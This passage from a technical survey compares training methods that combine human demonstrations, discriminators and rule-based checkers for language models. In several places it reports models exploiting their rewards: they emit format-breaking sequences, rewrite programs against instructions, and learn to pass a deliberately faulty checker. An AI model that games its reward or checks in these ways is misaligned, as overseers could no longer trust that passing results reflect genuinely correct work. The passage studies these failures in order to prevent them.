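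The policy still needed the hand-written penalties when it was trained with the discriminator. Without them, the policy went back to exploiting its reward, this time with sequences that broke the format for writing down chords. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed most of the problem. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456, presumably because the policy responded less to the melody.

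The discriminator's inputs affected the results here too. When it received the melody along with the chords, diversity fell to 23.5 and harmony to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorised particular pairs of melody and chords, much as the discriminator in the block-lifting task memorised where the blocks started.

### Demonstrations combined with a checker

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compared a rule-based reward with the same reward combined with a co-trained discriminator. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two:

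reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

Here D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer. A wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks. If the product used the log-odds instead of D, a correct answer with D = 0.1 would get a reward of −2.2 and a wrong one 0, so the policy would do better by answering wrongly. With D itself, the correct answer gets 0.1.

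The first task was to fix faulty programs. The checker ran software tests, and the demonstrations were fixes by human programmers. When trained on the tests alone, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone, while keeping edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. The discriminator had apparently learned to recognize what human fixes look like, but not whether a fix works.

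In story writing, a language model served as the checker by comparing each story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different language model. Its stories were also more varied and closer in style to human ones than those from training on the checker alone.

The third task tested exploitation directly, using number puzzles and a deliberately faulty checker. The model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the fault. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with very little exploitation. An answer that exploits the fault can pass the checker, but if the answer looks unlike the demonstrations, D is low and so is the reward. The discriminator thus compensated for a flaw in the hand-specified outcome reward, which potential-based shaping can't do.

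Damani and colleagues argue that the product naturally puts correctness first, which is true for any single answer but not always for a whole policy. A policy that passes 80% of the time with an average D of 0.3 earns 0.24, less than the 0.30 earned by one that passes 60% of the time with an average D of 0.5. This trade-off didn't noticeably reduce accuracy in the bug-fixing test.

AIRL-S, described in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), may be the method most similar to success visitation matching. It co-trains a process reward model adversarially on reasoning that led to correct answers and adds a binary outcome reward.

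### Demonstrations without a checker

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) removes the checker. Its method, RARO, trains one language model as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question. The critic reads that answer next to an expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer, a fraction of 1 for a tie, and 0 otherwise.

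The first critic evaluated one answer at a time. As the policy approached the expert's level, this critic's judgments became guesses, which made the rewards noisy and training unstable. GAIL's discriminator has the same problem. Comparing two answers and allowing ties made training stable. The critic also trained on answers from the whole run so that it could still recognize earlier mistakes.

RARO, which trains without a checker, beat the best other method of this kind by 13.7 percentage points on puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24, and by 8.2 points on harder mathematics. On the puzzles, it nearly matched training with a rule-based checker. On the harder mathematics, it improved with scale similarly to rule-based training.

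This seems to conflict with the bug-fixing result, where the discriminator alone didn't improve accuracy. A likely reason is that RARO's critic reasons before it decides and has an expert answer to compare with. On the puzzles, it can do the arithmetic and act almost as a checker. It is much harder to judge whether a program works by reading it, and the discriminator in the bug-fixing test was a classifier that didn't write out any reasoning. RARO also produced better poems than the methods it was compared with, with a win rate against expert poems that was 19.1 percentage points higher, but the judge was another language model.

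A discriminator that labels every expert answer positive and every model answer negative may learn the expert's style instead of the quality of the reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the labels to prevent this. The model's own reasoning counts as positive if it reaches the same answer as the expert. The negatives are reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert solutions with errors deliberately inserted. The altered solutions keep the expert's style, so style no longer separates the two sets. A model can still reach the expert's answer through faulty reasoning, and the discriminator then learns to reward that reasoning.
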